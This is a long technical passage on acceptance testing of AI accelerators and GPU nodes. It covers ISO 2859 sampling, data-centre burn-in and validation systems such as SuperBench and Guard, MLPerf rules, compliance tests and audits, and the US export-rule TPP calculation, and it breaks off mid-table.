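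Slow devices may also be grouped together. On Longhorn, a V100 cluster, 18% of the GPUs were 6 to 7% slower than the fastest. If these slow GPUs were scattered at random, 55% of four-GPU jobs would include at least one. Sinha and colleagues put the share of such jobs at 40 to 50%, which would be consistent with slow GPUs sharing servers.

### Acceptance sampling under ISO 2859

Rejecting a delivery whenever the sample contains a defective device can be unfair to the seller. If the buyer tests 598 devices and allows no defective ones, a delivery with a defect rate of only 0.1% will fail 45% of the time. If the buyer tests 950 devices and allows one defective device, the same delivery will fail 25% of the time, and a delivery with a defect rate of 0.5% will still have only a 5% chance of passing. More testing reduces the risk for both sides, as a more accurate measurement does for a single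 device.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), known as ISO 2859-1, provides ready-made plans of this kind. "By attributes" means that the inspector counts defective items or defects instead of using the measured values. For each lot, the plan gives a sample size and the maximum number of defective items allowed in the sample. The parties choose the plan by an acceptance quality limit (AQL), which ISO describes as the highest acceptable average percentage of defective items. Because the AQL is an average, a lot accepted under an AQL of 0.5% may contain more than 0.5% defective devices.

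Much of the buyer's protection comes from rules for changing the plan over time. Inspection starts at a normal level. If quality gets worse, the buyer switches to a stricter plan or stops accepting lots by sampling. If quality stays good, the buyer can take smaller samples and, since the January 2026 edition, skip inspecting randomly chosen lots.

These rules depend on results from earlier lots. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process, and requires lots from different producers or processes to be treated separately. A cloud company that receives accelerators every week can use it this way. A university that buys 64 GPUs once has no later lots to inspect more strictly, and would do better to test all 64.

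## Acceptance testing in data centres

Cloud companies buy accelerators by the thousand and still test every one, because one slow device can hold up a large training job. The GPUs combine their results after each training step, so all of them wait for the slowest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers, including three spares, with eight B200 GPUs in each. A single slow server stalls the whole job, and testing only a sample of each delivery could let one into the cluster.

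Operators usually test whole servers, which they call nodes. A node typically holds eight accelerators along with main processors, memory and network adapters, so it can be slow even when every accelerator meets its specification.

### Burn-in, link tests and trial workloads

New nodes first go through burn-in, a stress test that provokes early failures before a machine enters production (OpenStack, *Hardware Burn-in*). Standard tools load the processors, memory, disks and network. GPU-Burn is commonly used for GPUs, although it misses most silent faults. Test length varies widely. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, observes each new node for a period and then tests it for 24 hours. The AI company Reflection tests each new node for 2 to 2.5 hours and also tests complete racks of its GB300 machines, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

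Link tests come next. AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* presents a test framework that starts with the GPUs, moves on to the links inside each node and the network adapters, and ends with communication among many nodes. A node has to pass each phase before it enters the next, because otherwise a slow result in the last phase could come from any of the parts covered by the earlier phases.

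Testing all 276 pairs of 24 network adapters takes only 23 rounds, because 12 pairs can run at once without sharing an adapter. Microsoft uses this schedule, which comes from round-robin tournaments, and also has a shorter one that pairs nodes by the number of switches between them. In a network with three layers of switches, the shorter schedule needs three rounds for a cluster of any size, but it leaves most pairs untested.

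Trial workloads are short runs of real programs, such as a few hundred training steps of a language model. They can expose faults that tests of single parts miss. Microsoft found some A100 machines that multiplied matrices and exchanged data at full speed separately, but slowed down when they did both at once because the two streams of traffic interfered in the GPU's cache. Training programs routinely do both at once to save time, so customers would have encountered this fault. Microsoft now has a test that multiplies matrices during an all-reduce.

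Crusoe, another GPU cloud company, runs its burn-in inside virtual machines because its customers will use the GPUs that way. Whenever a new kind of fault turns up in production, Crusoe writes a test that would have caught it. The test set therefore grows, and older versions will have missed faults that newer ones find.

### A pass mark learned from the fleet

The best-documented acceptance system is SuperBench, which Microsoft runs on its Azure cloud. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Azure's A100 clusters, a failure or slowdown affected a customer's work every 17.5 hours on average. Of these incidents, 38.1% took more than a day to resolve, and the nodes involved stood idle in the meantime.

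Xiong and colleagues reject a node's specification as the pass mark because hardware specifications cannot reliably predict how fast a workload will run. Each program uses the arithmetic units, memory and links in different proportions, and the software affects how efficiently it uses them. An engineer therefore can't calculate from an A100's peak speed and bandwidth how many training steps per minute a healthy node should complete. Microsoft also had no list of known bad nodes that it could have used to calibrate a pass mark.

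Microsoft therefore derives the pass mark from the nodes themselves. When a new cluster is ready, the company runs the full set of tests on every node. For each test, a program picks the node whose results are most similar to those of the other nodes and uses it as the reference. The program then sets aside all nodes whose similarity to the reference is 0.95 or less, picks a new reference from the rest, and repeats this until all the remaining nodes score above 0.95.

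Similarity is 1 minus a distance d, which compares all the speeds recorded during a run instead of their averages. Let F(x) be the share of steps in which a node ran at speed x or slower. For two nodes,

d = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| / max(F₁(x), F₂(x)) dx.

Suppose one node always processes 100 samples per second and another always processes 97. The fraction is 1 between 97 and 100 and 0 everywhere else, so the integral is 3 samples per second. It would be 180 if the program counted samples per minute. Xiong and colleagues say they normalize the distance to between 0 and 1, but the printed formula has no divisor that would do this. A natural divisor is the highest speed in either run. The distance is then 3/100 = 0.03 and the similarity is 0.97, so the slower node passes.

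On this reading, a threshold of 0.95 allows a steady node to be just under 5% slower than the reference. That fits the example rules in the software's manual, Microsoft's *Data Diagnosis*. They label a machine defective if it is more than 5% worse than a baseline on tests such as memory bandwidth or language-model training.

The distance is much stricter with nodes that stall. A node that runs at 100 in nine steps out of ten and at 50 in the tenth has an average speed of 95. But between 50 and 100 its F is 0.1 while the reference's is 0, so the fraction is again 1. With the same divisor, the distance is 0.5, and the node fails badly. If the reference also dropped to 50 in one step out of twenty, the distance would be 0.25. This strictness makes sense for training, where one stalled node makes all the others wait.

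After the program has learned the reference, later checks count only the differences that make a node worse, so an unusually fast node passes.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 144 virtual machines with AMD's MI250X. For four of five models, it separated healthy from defective nodes by a wider margin than either of two standard statistical methods. But the margins were based on each method's own classification of nodes as healthy or defective, so a wide margin doesn't show that the classification was correct.

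### What a learned pass mark cannot see

A pass mark learned from the fleet cannot reveal a shortfall that the whole fleet shares. If a firmware error slows every node by 10%, the reference is 10% slower too, and every node passes. SuperBench would also have passed every GTX 970, because all of those cards had the same slow half-gigabyte of memory.

A shortfall can go undetected even if it affects only some of the nodes. If 60% of a cluster comes from a slow production lot, the reference node will probably be a slow one, and the program will exclude the fast nodes as outliers when it sets the pass mark. Both groups then pass later checks, because slow nodes match the reference and the checks do not flag nodes for being faster.

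Wear causes a subtler version of the problem. Microsoft periodically updates its criteria from new results, so if all the nodes in a cluster slow down together as they age, the updated criteria will become less strict.

Xiong and colleagues present SuperBench as a way to find defects among copies of the same system, which is a narrower aim than conformity assessment. To check whether a whole delivery falls short, a buyer needs an external figure, such as the sustained speeds that AMD publishes for its GPUs or results from another site. Microsoft's SuperBench software accepts such figures in a baseline file, and according to the manual, baselines will be published for some types of machine. *ClusterBench* recommends comparing each part of a node with the value measured when the machine was new. This reveals wear across the whole fleet but misses faults that were already present at that first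 measurement.

### Choosing tests by their benefit per minute

Testing uses up time that the operator could sell. Xiong and colleagues put the price of 1,024 A100 GPUs on Azure at about $3 million a month, so a full day of testing them all would cost roughly $100,000. After the first full test, SuperBench therefore runs only the tests that are likely to be worth the time they take.

It first estimates how likely each node is to have an incident during the next job, using a statistical model trained on past incidents, the node's age and its own history. If 100 nodes each have a 0.2% chance, the chance that at least one of them interrupts the job is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. When that risk p exceeds a limit set by the operator, SuperBench adds tests until the remaining risk is low enough:

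remaining risk = p × (1 − C).

Here C is the share of previously found defective nodes that the chosen tests would have caught. Suppose the full set of tests found ten defective nodes. Test A takes 2 minutes and found two of them. Test B takes 6 minutes and found three, including one that A also found. A lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points, or 1.8 per minute, and B lowers it by 5.4 points, or 0.9 per minute, so SuperBench runs A first. The risk falls to 14.4%. If the limit is 12%, SuperBench has to run B as well. The two tests together would have caught four of the ten nodes, so the risk falls to 10.8% and testing stops.

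This method always takes the best next step. It may not find the best combination of tests, but checking every combination would take far too long. If no test in the full set can detect a fault, that fault never adds a node to the list of defective nodes, so it does not affect C.

### One node in ten

While setting up new clusters over 90 days, Microsoft tested more than 24,000 A100 GPUs in about 3,000 virtual machines. SuperBench labelled 10.36% of these nodes defective. A node could fail more than one test, and some of the tests appear below.

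| Test | Share of nodes that failed |
|---|---|
| Network adapter sending data to itself | 6.04% |
| Copying between main processor and GPU | 2.03% |
| Training the language model BERT | 1.59% |
| Main-processor latency | 1.33% |
| Matrix multiplication during an all-reduce | 0.33% |
| All-reduce over NVLink | 0.30% |
| Matrix multiplication alone | 0.23% |

Arithmetic faults were the rarest on the list. A buyer who had checked only the speed of matrix multiplication, the figure that dominates datasheets, would have found about one in 45 of the defective nodes. Most of the others had trouble moving data to or from the GPUs. The 10.36% counts nodes that failed a test outright or fell short of the learned threshold, whatever their datasheets specified, so it is not strictly a rate of nonconformity.

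Vendors test their hardware before delivery, but according to Xiong and colleagues, they usually test one component at a time and in conditions that differ from those in the data centre. Azure's data centres in the tropics had 35 times as many network links with high error rates as those at higher latitudes. GPUs in the warmer parts of a rack may also slow down, since the vendor gives them all the same cooling. A node can therefore pass careful tests at the factory and still fail where it is installed.

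SuperBench's best-known result, an increase of up to 22.61 times in the time between incidents, comes from a simulation. Over 30 simulated days, nodes ran for 11.59 hours between incidents without validation and for 262.05 hours with SuperBench's selected tests. Running the full set of tests each time gave 236.26 hours and occupied each node for 100 hours, compared with 8 for the selected tests. The simulation assumes that the full set finds every fault, and that removing a bad node takes an hour with validation while repairs take a day and a half without it. The first assumption is certainly too generous, because stress tests are known to miss silent errors, so the real gain must be smaller than 22.61 times by an unknown amount.

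Microsoft has kept using the system. The journal version, by Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that the system validates hundreds of thousands of GPUs every year.

### Spare parts that hide wear

Makers build spare parts into accelerators so that a small defect does not ruin the device. The A100 has spare rows in every bank of its memory. When a row starts to fail, the chip redirects its address to a spare row, and programs can keep using the same address. Unlike an MI325X with retired pages, an A100 that has used some of its spare rows still reports its full memory.

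A node that has replaced faulty memory rows may still run more slowly. In Microsoft's data, 3.19% of nodes had replaced rows after one to ten correctable errors, and 5.6% of these ran some workloads too slowly. Another 0.18% had replaced rows after more than ten errors, and 83.3% of these were slow. Removing only the second group would miss about half of the slow nodes with replaced rows. In a fleet of 10,000 nodes, 18 of the 319 nodes in the first group would be slow, compared with 15 of the 18 in the second.

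Networks also have spares, and each switch that connects Azure's A100 nodes has more links to the rest of the network than it needs. On a test cluster of 24 nodes, Xiong and colleagues found that performance held up as long as at least half of these extra links worked. Once some switches had lost more than half, several pairs of nodes exchanged data much more slowly when all pairs were active at once, a problem that testing one pair at a time could have missed.

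Spares also encourage incomplete repairs. If several links have broken and a job slows down, replacing one link may be enough to get it running again, so the operator stops there. The next broken link then causes another incident. Xiong and colleagues see this in the history of individual nodes, where the average time to the next incident fell from 719 hours after the first to 152 hours after the twentieth. Part of this drop is probably a selection effect, because only the worst nodes reach twenty incidents, so the average would fall even if no node got worse with time.

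A device that has used a spare memory row still meets every declared characteristic, but it has fewer spares left to replace rows that fail later. Datasheets do not normally specify how many spares a device should have on delivery. A buyer can ask for the number of replaced rows, which the GPU's driver reports, and set a limit in the contract.

### Grey nodes at Amazon

A grey node is a server that passes standard health checks but runs real workloads more slowly than its peers. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon looks for such nodes in clusters with thousands of GPUs.

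One cause of slow training was a broken network adapter that nobody noticed. Each GPU normally has its own adapter, but if one fails, NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, sends that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter and raises no hardware alarm. In one of Amazon's nodes, GPU 7's traffic went through GPU 0's adapter, which then had to carry twice as much. Each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. The node still passed the usual NCCL test, which lasts only a few seconds and mainly checks that the data arrives correctly. In a job with 1,000 GPUs, a 3.6% loss wastes as much capacity as 36 idle GPUs.

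The same kind of fault can look different with other software. Reflection's engineers found that broken adapters made their jobs hang, because a bug in NCCL 2.27 kept the error from reaching the training program.

Heat was another cause. Liu and colleagues compare four GPUs:

| GPU | Temperature | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 °C | 1.93 GHz |
| 1 | 60 °C | 1.93 GHz |
| 2 | 69 °C | 1.78 GHz |
| 3 | 77 °C | 1.38 GHz |

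The hottest of the four GPUs ran at a clock speed 28% lower than the coolest. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rising temperature, which is likely, but the readings come from different chips rather than from one chip as it warmed up, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between devices. Burn-in can miss such a GPU because it often ends before the heat has built up, and because it tests whether the chip works rather than whether it maintains its speed.

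Other nodes drew 10 to 15% less power than the cluster's average and calculated more slowly, although their clocks and utilization looked normal. In some cases, poor settings for the main processors, rather than faults in the accelerators, reduced training speed by up to 15%.

Amazon's system, Guard, monitors nodes during training and tests suspicious ones separately. Every 30 to 60 seconds it collects temperatures, clocks, power and network errors, and compares each node with others in the same job. It flags a node only if several readings stay abnormal for some time. The response depends on how much the job has slowed. If training is as fast as before, the node stays in the job under closer observation. If training is about 10% slower, Amazon replaces the node at the next checkpoint, when the program saves its progress. If it is 20% or more slower, Amazon restarts the job immediately with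 a healthy node. Like SuperBench's learned mark, Guard's comparison between nodes cannot detect a slowdown that affects all of them.

A flagged node goes into quarantine for a test of one to two hours, which Amazon calls a sweep. The first part measures the sustained speed of each GPU and of the links between GPUs. The second runs a job across the node and one other. Amazon also tried groups of four and eight, but two nodes were enough to reveal most network faults.

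Guard wrongly flagged 124 nodes in a sample of 1,000 healthy ones and missed 78 in a sample of 1,000 grey ones. If 2% of a 1,000-node cluster were grey, one round of checks at these rates would flag about 18 of the 20 grey nodes along with 122 healthy ones. Replacing hardware on that evidence alone would be wasteful, so Amazon starts with steps that are easy to reverse and repeats the health checks after each one.

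Liu and colleagues report that the variation in step time from run to run fell from 20% to 1%, and the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10. They also compare the system at several stages by utilization (the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed that training uses) and the average time until a failure.

| Checks in use | Utilization | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in and NCCL tests | 5% | 6.6 hours |
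| Same, with sweeps | 10% | 8.1 hours |
| Same, with monitoring during training | 14% | 9.2 hours |
| Same, with improved sweeps | 17% | 16.7 hours |

The advertised gain of up to 1.7 times compares the last row with the second. Compared with burn-in and NCCL tests alone, the gain would be 3.4 times. These results come from production training over several months, so other improvements during that time may account for part of the gain. A utilization of 17% is still low, and grey nodes are unlikely to explain most of the remaining shortfall.

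### Repair and requalification

CoreWeave's *Ask an Engineer* reports that some nodes run perfectly for weeks after burn-in before a problem appears. Acceptance testing is therefore the first of many checks.

Operators differ on when to repeat acceptance tests. *ClusterBench* proposes checking individual components daily or weekly, because a slower result then points to the degraded part. Amazon repeats its test sweep only after an alarm or a repair. Microsoft also tests after firmware updates and before some jobs. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) describes a short test that users can run immediately before a large job to catch temporary problems, such as a hot GPU or memory that an earlier program has not released. Testing on a fixed schedule finds gradual decline that nobody has noticed, while testing only after an alarm takes less machine time but depends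 on the alarm working.

Newly introduced hardware can fail often enough to justify frequent checks. Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day in a cluster of recently launched accelerators when more than 1,600 were in use. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before the calculations had started, so some nodes were probably already faulty. Microsoft began to test nodes before assigning them to a job and automated most of the repair process. The longest uninterrupted run of a large job rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 in July, though it dipped to 26 in May. Detecting a faulty node and validating its replacement took an average of 55.5 hours in March and 5 in August, excluding the wait for the physical repair.

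Repaired nodes need the same test as new ones, because a reboot can clear the symptoms without fixing the fault. Reflection puts each repaired node through its full acceptance test and tracks repeated failures, with a limit of two for each type of check. Amazon goes straight to replacing a node that needs attention three times within a week.

### What contracts promise

Large buyers seldom publish the acceptance terms of their purchase contracts, but public procurement gives some idea of what such terms can look like. *ClusterBench* describes the JUPITER supercomputer's benchmark suite, which has 16 application programs and 7 synthetic tests. The designers built the suite for the machine's purchase and planned to use it for acceptance as well. Bidders could therefore know in advance which programs their machine would have to run.

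Cloud providers tend to promise a process for testing or repairing hardware. CoreWeave states in its documentation that "any deviation from specifications" triggers an automatic repair, and that it replaces nodes it cannot fix. Taken literally, this would cover a GPU that is 0.1% too slow. CoreWeave can't intend this, because healthy GPUs of the same model differ by several percent. Without a named test and a tolerance, a customer would struggle to show that CoreWeave had broken its promise. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers something easier to verify. According to its *Deep health checks*, customers of its SageMaker service can request a hardware test when they create a cluster, and each node must pass before it accepts work.

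In all these cases the provider writes the test and judges the result, so the customer relies on a first-party check, which matters most in a dispute. Xiong and colleagues regard a passed validation as proof, from the provider's point of view, that the customer's own program is responsible for a problem, but their data give the customer grounds to object. When they ran six common workloads on nodes that had become slow, 21.5% of them were slow on only one of the six. A node can therefore pass every test in the provider's set and still be slow for the one program the customer rents it to run. Customers with a large contract can guard against this by adding their own program to the acceptance test, with a minimum speed and the right to repeat the test after every repair.

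## Audited benchmarks and test standards

CoreWeave and Amazon write their own acceptance tests and judge the results themselves. Chip makers who want outsiders to believe a speed claim often use MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry association MLCommons. Competitors agree on the tests in advance and inspect one another's results. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system answers queries with a trained model.

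### Fixed models and accuracy targets

In MLPerf Inference, a standard program called LoadGen sends the queries and records the answers. In the Offline scenario, it sends all the queries at once and measures throughput. In the Server scenario, the queries arrive at irregular intervals, and the system has to answer nearly all of them within a time limit. Two other scenarios measure response time, one for single queries and one for small groups of queries.

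An MLPerf result counts only if the system's answers are accurate enough. A benchmark name ending in "-99" or "-99.9" means that the system must reach 99% or 99.9% of the target accuracy. Submitters may use 4-bit weights if the system still meets this requirement, but they can't gain speed by rounding the weights so coarsely that accuracy falls below the required level.

In the closed division everyone runs the same model, so differences in speed come from the hardware and software. According to Dell Technologies, submitters in the open division may retrain the model or change how they process inputs and outputs, and the accuracy limits do not apply. MLCommons' *Submission Rules* require error-correcting memory for closed data-centre entries, though this does not protect against arithmetic errors.

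Response times need many queries, because the rules look at the slowest few percent. An early version of MLPerf's *Inference Rules* shows how its writers chose the number. To be 99% confident that a measured 90th percentile is right to within half a percentage point, a tester needs

n = 2.576² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.005² ≈ 23,900 queries,

which the rules rounded up to 24,576. For the 99th percentile, with a tolerance of 0.05 points, the number rises to about 263,000.

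### Can customers buy it?

MLCommons also sorts results by whether customers can get the system. For the "Available" category, the submitter must have a price, must have shipped or rented the system to at least one outside customer, and must be able to supply others by the submission date. The software must be available too. A submitter can still pick the fastest devices from its stock, because the availability rules do not require a random choice. Healthy GPUs differ in performance by several percent, so this could raise the score by a few percent.

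The "Preview" category is for systems that will soon be on sale. The submitter may use private software and identify it only by a checksum, so outsiders cannot repeat the run. In return, the submitter must enter the system again as "Available", normally in the next round at least 140 days later, and match or beat the earlier speed, allowing for noise. Otherwise MLCommons marks the Preview result as invalid. A third category covers research and internal systems.

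For example, Rißka reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that NVIDIA entered its 72-GPU Rubin rack as a Preview system in the September 2026 inference round. NVIDIA cut Rubin's declared memory bandwidth a month later, but it cannot lower the Preview score in the same way. It could still maintain the score despite the slower memory by improving its software.

### Competitors as reviewers

Submitters run the benchmark on their own machines, so the measurement is a first-party check. Each submitter then uploads its code, logs and a description of the system, and the other submitters have a week to object. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. Each submitter must review at least one other entry, and the rules pair submitters by their number of results, so the two with the most results review each other. The public can see the code and results only after they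 are published, about four weeks after the deadline.

If the review committee upholds an objection, the submitter must fix the entry, move it to the open division or withdraw it. The committee can waive a correction that changes performance by less than 2% and does not affect the ranking. Members try to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus" and vote if they fail. Each submitting organisation has one vote, even on its own entry. Chairs who have not submitted anything break ties, and if none of them can, a random number generator does.

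The MLPerf rules describe this as balancing interests rather than avoiding conflicts of interest. Rivals have an advantage over a hired inspector because their engineers know the likely tricks and gain from exposing them. But the interests may not balance. Server makers vote as separate organisations, and according to Rißka, 19 of NVIDIA's partners submitted results in September 2026. Many voters therefore sell the NVIDIA chips under review, though some also sell AMD's.

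Submitters also help write the tests. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026), MLCommons thanks employees of NVIDIA and Krai for leading work on the text-to-video benchmark, and employees of Dell and AMD for an image benchmark.

### The compliance tests

For closed entries, submitters also have to run tests that look for particular kinds of false result. The rules of 2024 listed four.

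TEST01 checks whether a system is less accurate during speed runs than during accuracy runs. The difference could otherwise go unnoticed, because submitters measure speed and accuracy separately. The test records some of the answers during a speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run.

TEST04 checks whether a system caches answers. LoadGen draws its queries from a limited set, so the same picture can come up many times, and a system could store its first answer and look it up instead of computing it again. When the test sends one input repeatedly, a system with a cache speeds up, while a system without one runs at about its usual speed. In 2024 only the image classifier ResNet-50 had to pass this test, and MLCommons later added the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. MLCommons probably chose these models because both do about the same work for every input. With texts of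 different lengths, repeating one short text would raise the speed even without a cache.

TEST05 checks whether a system's speed depends on known inputs. LoadGen uses random numbers to choose its queries, and submitters receive the starting values, or seeds, a week before the deadline, so they could tune their software to that exact sequence. The test repeats the run with other seeds, and the speed should hardly change. A later list of required tests no longer includes TEST05.

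TEST06 is for language models, whose speed MLPerf measures in tokens per second. A system could inflate this figure by reporting tokens it never produced or by adding extra end-of-text markers after the answer. The test checks that the reported token count matches the length of the output and that an answer has at most one end marker. If the system reports its first token early to show a short waiting time, that token must match the first one in the finished answer.

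For Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, the 2024 rules required only TEST06, which does not check whether the answers are as good in the speed run as in the accuracy run. Comparing the answers word for word would be difficult because a server groups queries differently from run to run. This can change the order of additions and the rounding, and sometimes the next word.

A submitter that fails a compliance test must give the committee an adequate explanation, but is not automatically disqualified. The tests cover only some of the rules, and submitters run them without supervision.

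### What an auditor does

In an audit, someone other than the submitter takes charge of the benchmark run. The inference rules have allowed up to two audits per round, one of a submission drawn at random and one of a submission that the review committee may choose. Only Available systems can be audited. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, last updated in 2022, describes the procedure.

The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and logs in to the machine remotely, or watches a shared screen and dictates the commands. The audit takes four hours to several days. The auditor first checks the processors, memory, accelerators and network adapters against the submitted description, and then the operating system, drivers and code. Next, the auditor has the submitter rerun some or all of the benchmarks. By convention, a speed difference of more than 2% counts as material. This tolerance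 would make little sense if the auditor used another machine, because AMD's partners, using their own servers, have measured speeds up to 4% different from AMD's.

To find hidden caching, the auditor may ask the submitter to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. On a system without hidden caching, the answers get worse while the speed stays about the same. If the answers stay good, the software cannot have used the model to produce them.

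Software may also recognise the benchmark and take shortcuts that would not help any other program. The submitter therefore has to show that its optimisations are general, perhaps by running the same model with a different vocabulary size. For entries with power measurements, the auditor also asks about clock and fan settings and checks that the power log covers the same period as the test.

Jiang specifies no penalty for failure. If the auditor finds a discrepancy in the hardware or software, the submitter has to explain it in writing, and MLCommons' committee reviews the explanation.

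Any MLCommons member can also object after publication, but only if correcting the violation would lower the performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection and, if they find merit in it, appoint an investigator without a conflict of interest. Reviewers can therefore demand a correction before publication if a violation inflates a result by 3%, but members can't object to it afterwards.

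### AMD's instructions for repeating its results

AMD has published the raw code and, in *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), the commands for repeating its April 2026 results on servers with eight MI355X GPUs.

The user first downloads a container, a package holding the benchmark software in the versions AMD used, and then downloads the test questions and AMD's 4-bit version of the model. The user then starts one script for the speed run and another for the accuracy run, and a third script calculates the accuracy score. The log shows the speed and whether the run was valid.

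Arunachalam and colleagues include sample outputs, so users know roughly what to expect. These are the figures for Llama 2 70B:

| Scenario | GPUs | Tokens per second | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 8 | 103,480 | 12,935 |
| Server | 8 | 100,282 | 12,535 |
| Interactive (stricter time limits) | 8 | 73,608 | 9,201 |
| Offline, several servers | 87 | 1,042,110 | 11,978 |
| Server, several servers | 87 | 1,016,375 | 11,682 |

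The per-GPU figures in the last two rows assume that the sample comes from the 87-GPU cluster in AMD's submission. If so, each GPU is about 7% slower in a cluster than in a single server, and strict time limits reduce its speed much more.

The single-server offline run lasted 67 minutes, long enough for heat and power limits to take effect, unlike the half-millisecond test behind the DGX Spark's petaflop figure.

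This is good documentation, and a buyer with the same hardware could use it as an acceptance test. But the sample log for the Server scenario contains two sets of statistics, one with 265 scheduled queries per second and the other with 360. The second fits the headline speed, so the first probably came from another run. Auditors compare scheduled queries per second in this scenario, so a buyer who relied on the wrong set would accept a server 26% too slow.

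The number 87 is also odd, since each server has eight GPUs. Arunachalam and colleagues explain that AMD left out some GPUs in the cluster because they were not healthy. Eleven servers would hold 88 GPUs, so at least one was missing from the first run. Twelve would hold 96, and AMD used 94 for another model, so at least two were missing from that run. The rules evidently permit this, and AMD disclosed it, but the score covers only the GPUs that worked.

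NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that AMD's nine partners came within 4% of AMD's own results. This is better evidence than a second run by AMD because it shows that the speed carries over to other companies' servers. However, the partners have an interest in AMD's success and may all have used its software.

### What a good score leaves open

MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* argues that only a test of the complete system, hardware and software together, can compare inference systems without favouring one design. More than 100 organisations are building inference chips, customers combine them with a dozen or more software frameworks and libraries, and the resulting systems differ by a factor of 1,000 in power and 100,000 in performance. ISO/IEC TR 17903 likewise treats actual throughput as a better measure than raw speed.

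The drawback is that a score cannot be traced to one part of the system. According to Rißka, Intel's scores with an unchanged set of four Arc Pro B70 cards rose by up to 36% between the April and September rounds of 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports gains of up to 1.6 times from NVIDIA's software over the same period. The chips had not changed, so a low score in April would have been weak evidence that either maker's chips missed their specifications.

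A high score does not confirm a datasheet either. Llama 2 70B does about 140 billion operations per token, so the offline figure of 12,935 tokens per second implies about 1,800 TFLOPS per GPU, plus the work of processing the prompts. AMD's chip can evidently do at least that much, but if a datasheet specified several times as much, this result would neither confirm nor refute it. The system description does not have to state the accelerator's clock speed, though it has a field for hardware notes, and the rules' sample entry for that field says that the hardware was overclocked.

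Makers also choose which results to submit. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim notes that in April 2026 Google entered no result for Ironwood, its current TPU, and AMD entered none for the language model DeepSeek-R1. AMD entered that model in September and took first place with 512 MI355X GPUs, while NVIDIA's large GB200 and GB300 systems had 288. Because AMD's cluster was larger, its first place is weak evidence of how the individual chips compare. AMD did not enter its newer MI400 series.

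The latest training round, v6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. Google (2026) published ten results, some on Ironwood and some on NVIDIA's GPUs. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that only NVIDIA's platform had results on every benchmark. A buyer should ask a chip's maker about any missing results, but they don't show that the chip is slow, because preparing an entry takes a lot of engineering time.

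Companies also choose how to present their scores. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the April results only partly comparable because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios and each emphasised its own strengths.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* restrict such advertising. Anyone who runs the benchmark without review must call the result "unverified". A comparison must state any difference in division, availability category or number of chips. Submitters may calculate performance per watt only from the system's measured power, not from a chip's rated power. The power rule matters for Rubin, which Rißka lists at 2,300 watts against at most 1,400 for the GB300. Rißka attributes a large part of Rubin's lead, up to 3.7 times in one comparison, to the higher power.

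A company that breaks these rules has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also criticise it publicly, bar it from future rounds or, if it persists, permanently mark its results as non-compliant. These penalties are for misleading advertising and do not compensate buyers. MLCommons gives no warranty for the benchmarks and accepts no responsibility for purchases based on them. A buyer who wants to rely on an MLPerf score should therefore put it in the purchase contract, with the benchmark version, scenario, software and number of GPUs.

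### Formal test standards

Standards bodies have also published methods for testing AI hardware. The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2937-2022, *Standard for Performance Benchmarking for Artificial Intelligence Server Systems*. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, published ITU-T F.748.11 (2020), *Metrics and evaluation methods for a deep neural network processor benchmark*. Judging by their titles, the first covers how to measure the performance of servers and the second that of processors, and neither sets a required speed.

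If a laboratory certifies that it tested a server according to IEEE 2937, it is certifying only how it took the measurements. The buyer still has to compare the results with a limit from a contract or datasheet.

In China, the prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a voluntary one, so a GB/T number on a test report does not mean the law required the test or that the product had to reach a minimum speed. Standards bodies also revise and withdraw standards, so a buyer who receives a certificate should ask which edition the laboratory used, what limit it applied, and whether its accreditation covers that test.

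## Independent laboratory tests under the US chip export rule

Unlike IEEE 2937, the US export rule of January 2026 sets limits for chips. It requires independent laboratories to check chips against those limits but does not specify a test method.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse a licence to export advanced AI chips to China or Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and that China and Macau will get no more than half as much of the product as US customers have received. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for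 Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as narrowly tailored to NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X, the two chips that BIS names as examples.

Only exports from the United States qualify. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license to ship chips to China from any other country, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first.

### Calculating TPP

The definition of TPP is in a technical note to entry 3A090 of the US export control list:

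TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of dense multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the datasheet's TFLOPS or TOPS figure. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter uses the one with the highest TPP.

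| Chip and format | Dense peak, TFLOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
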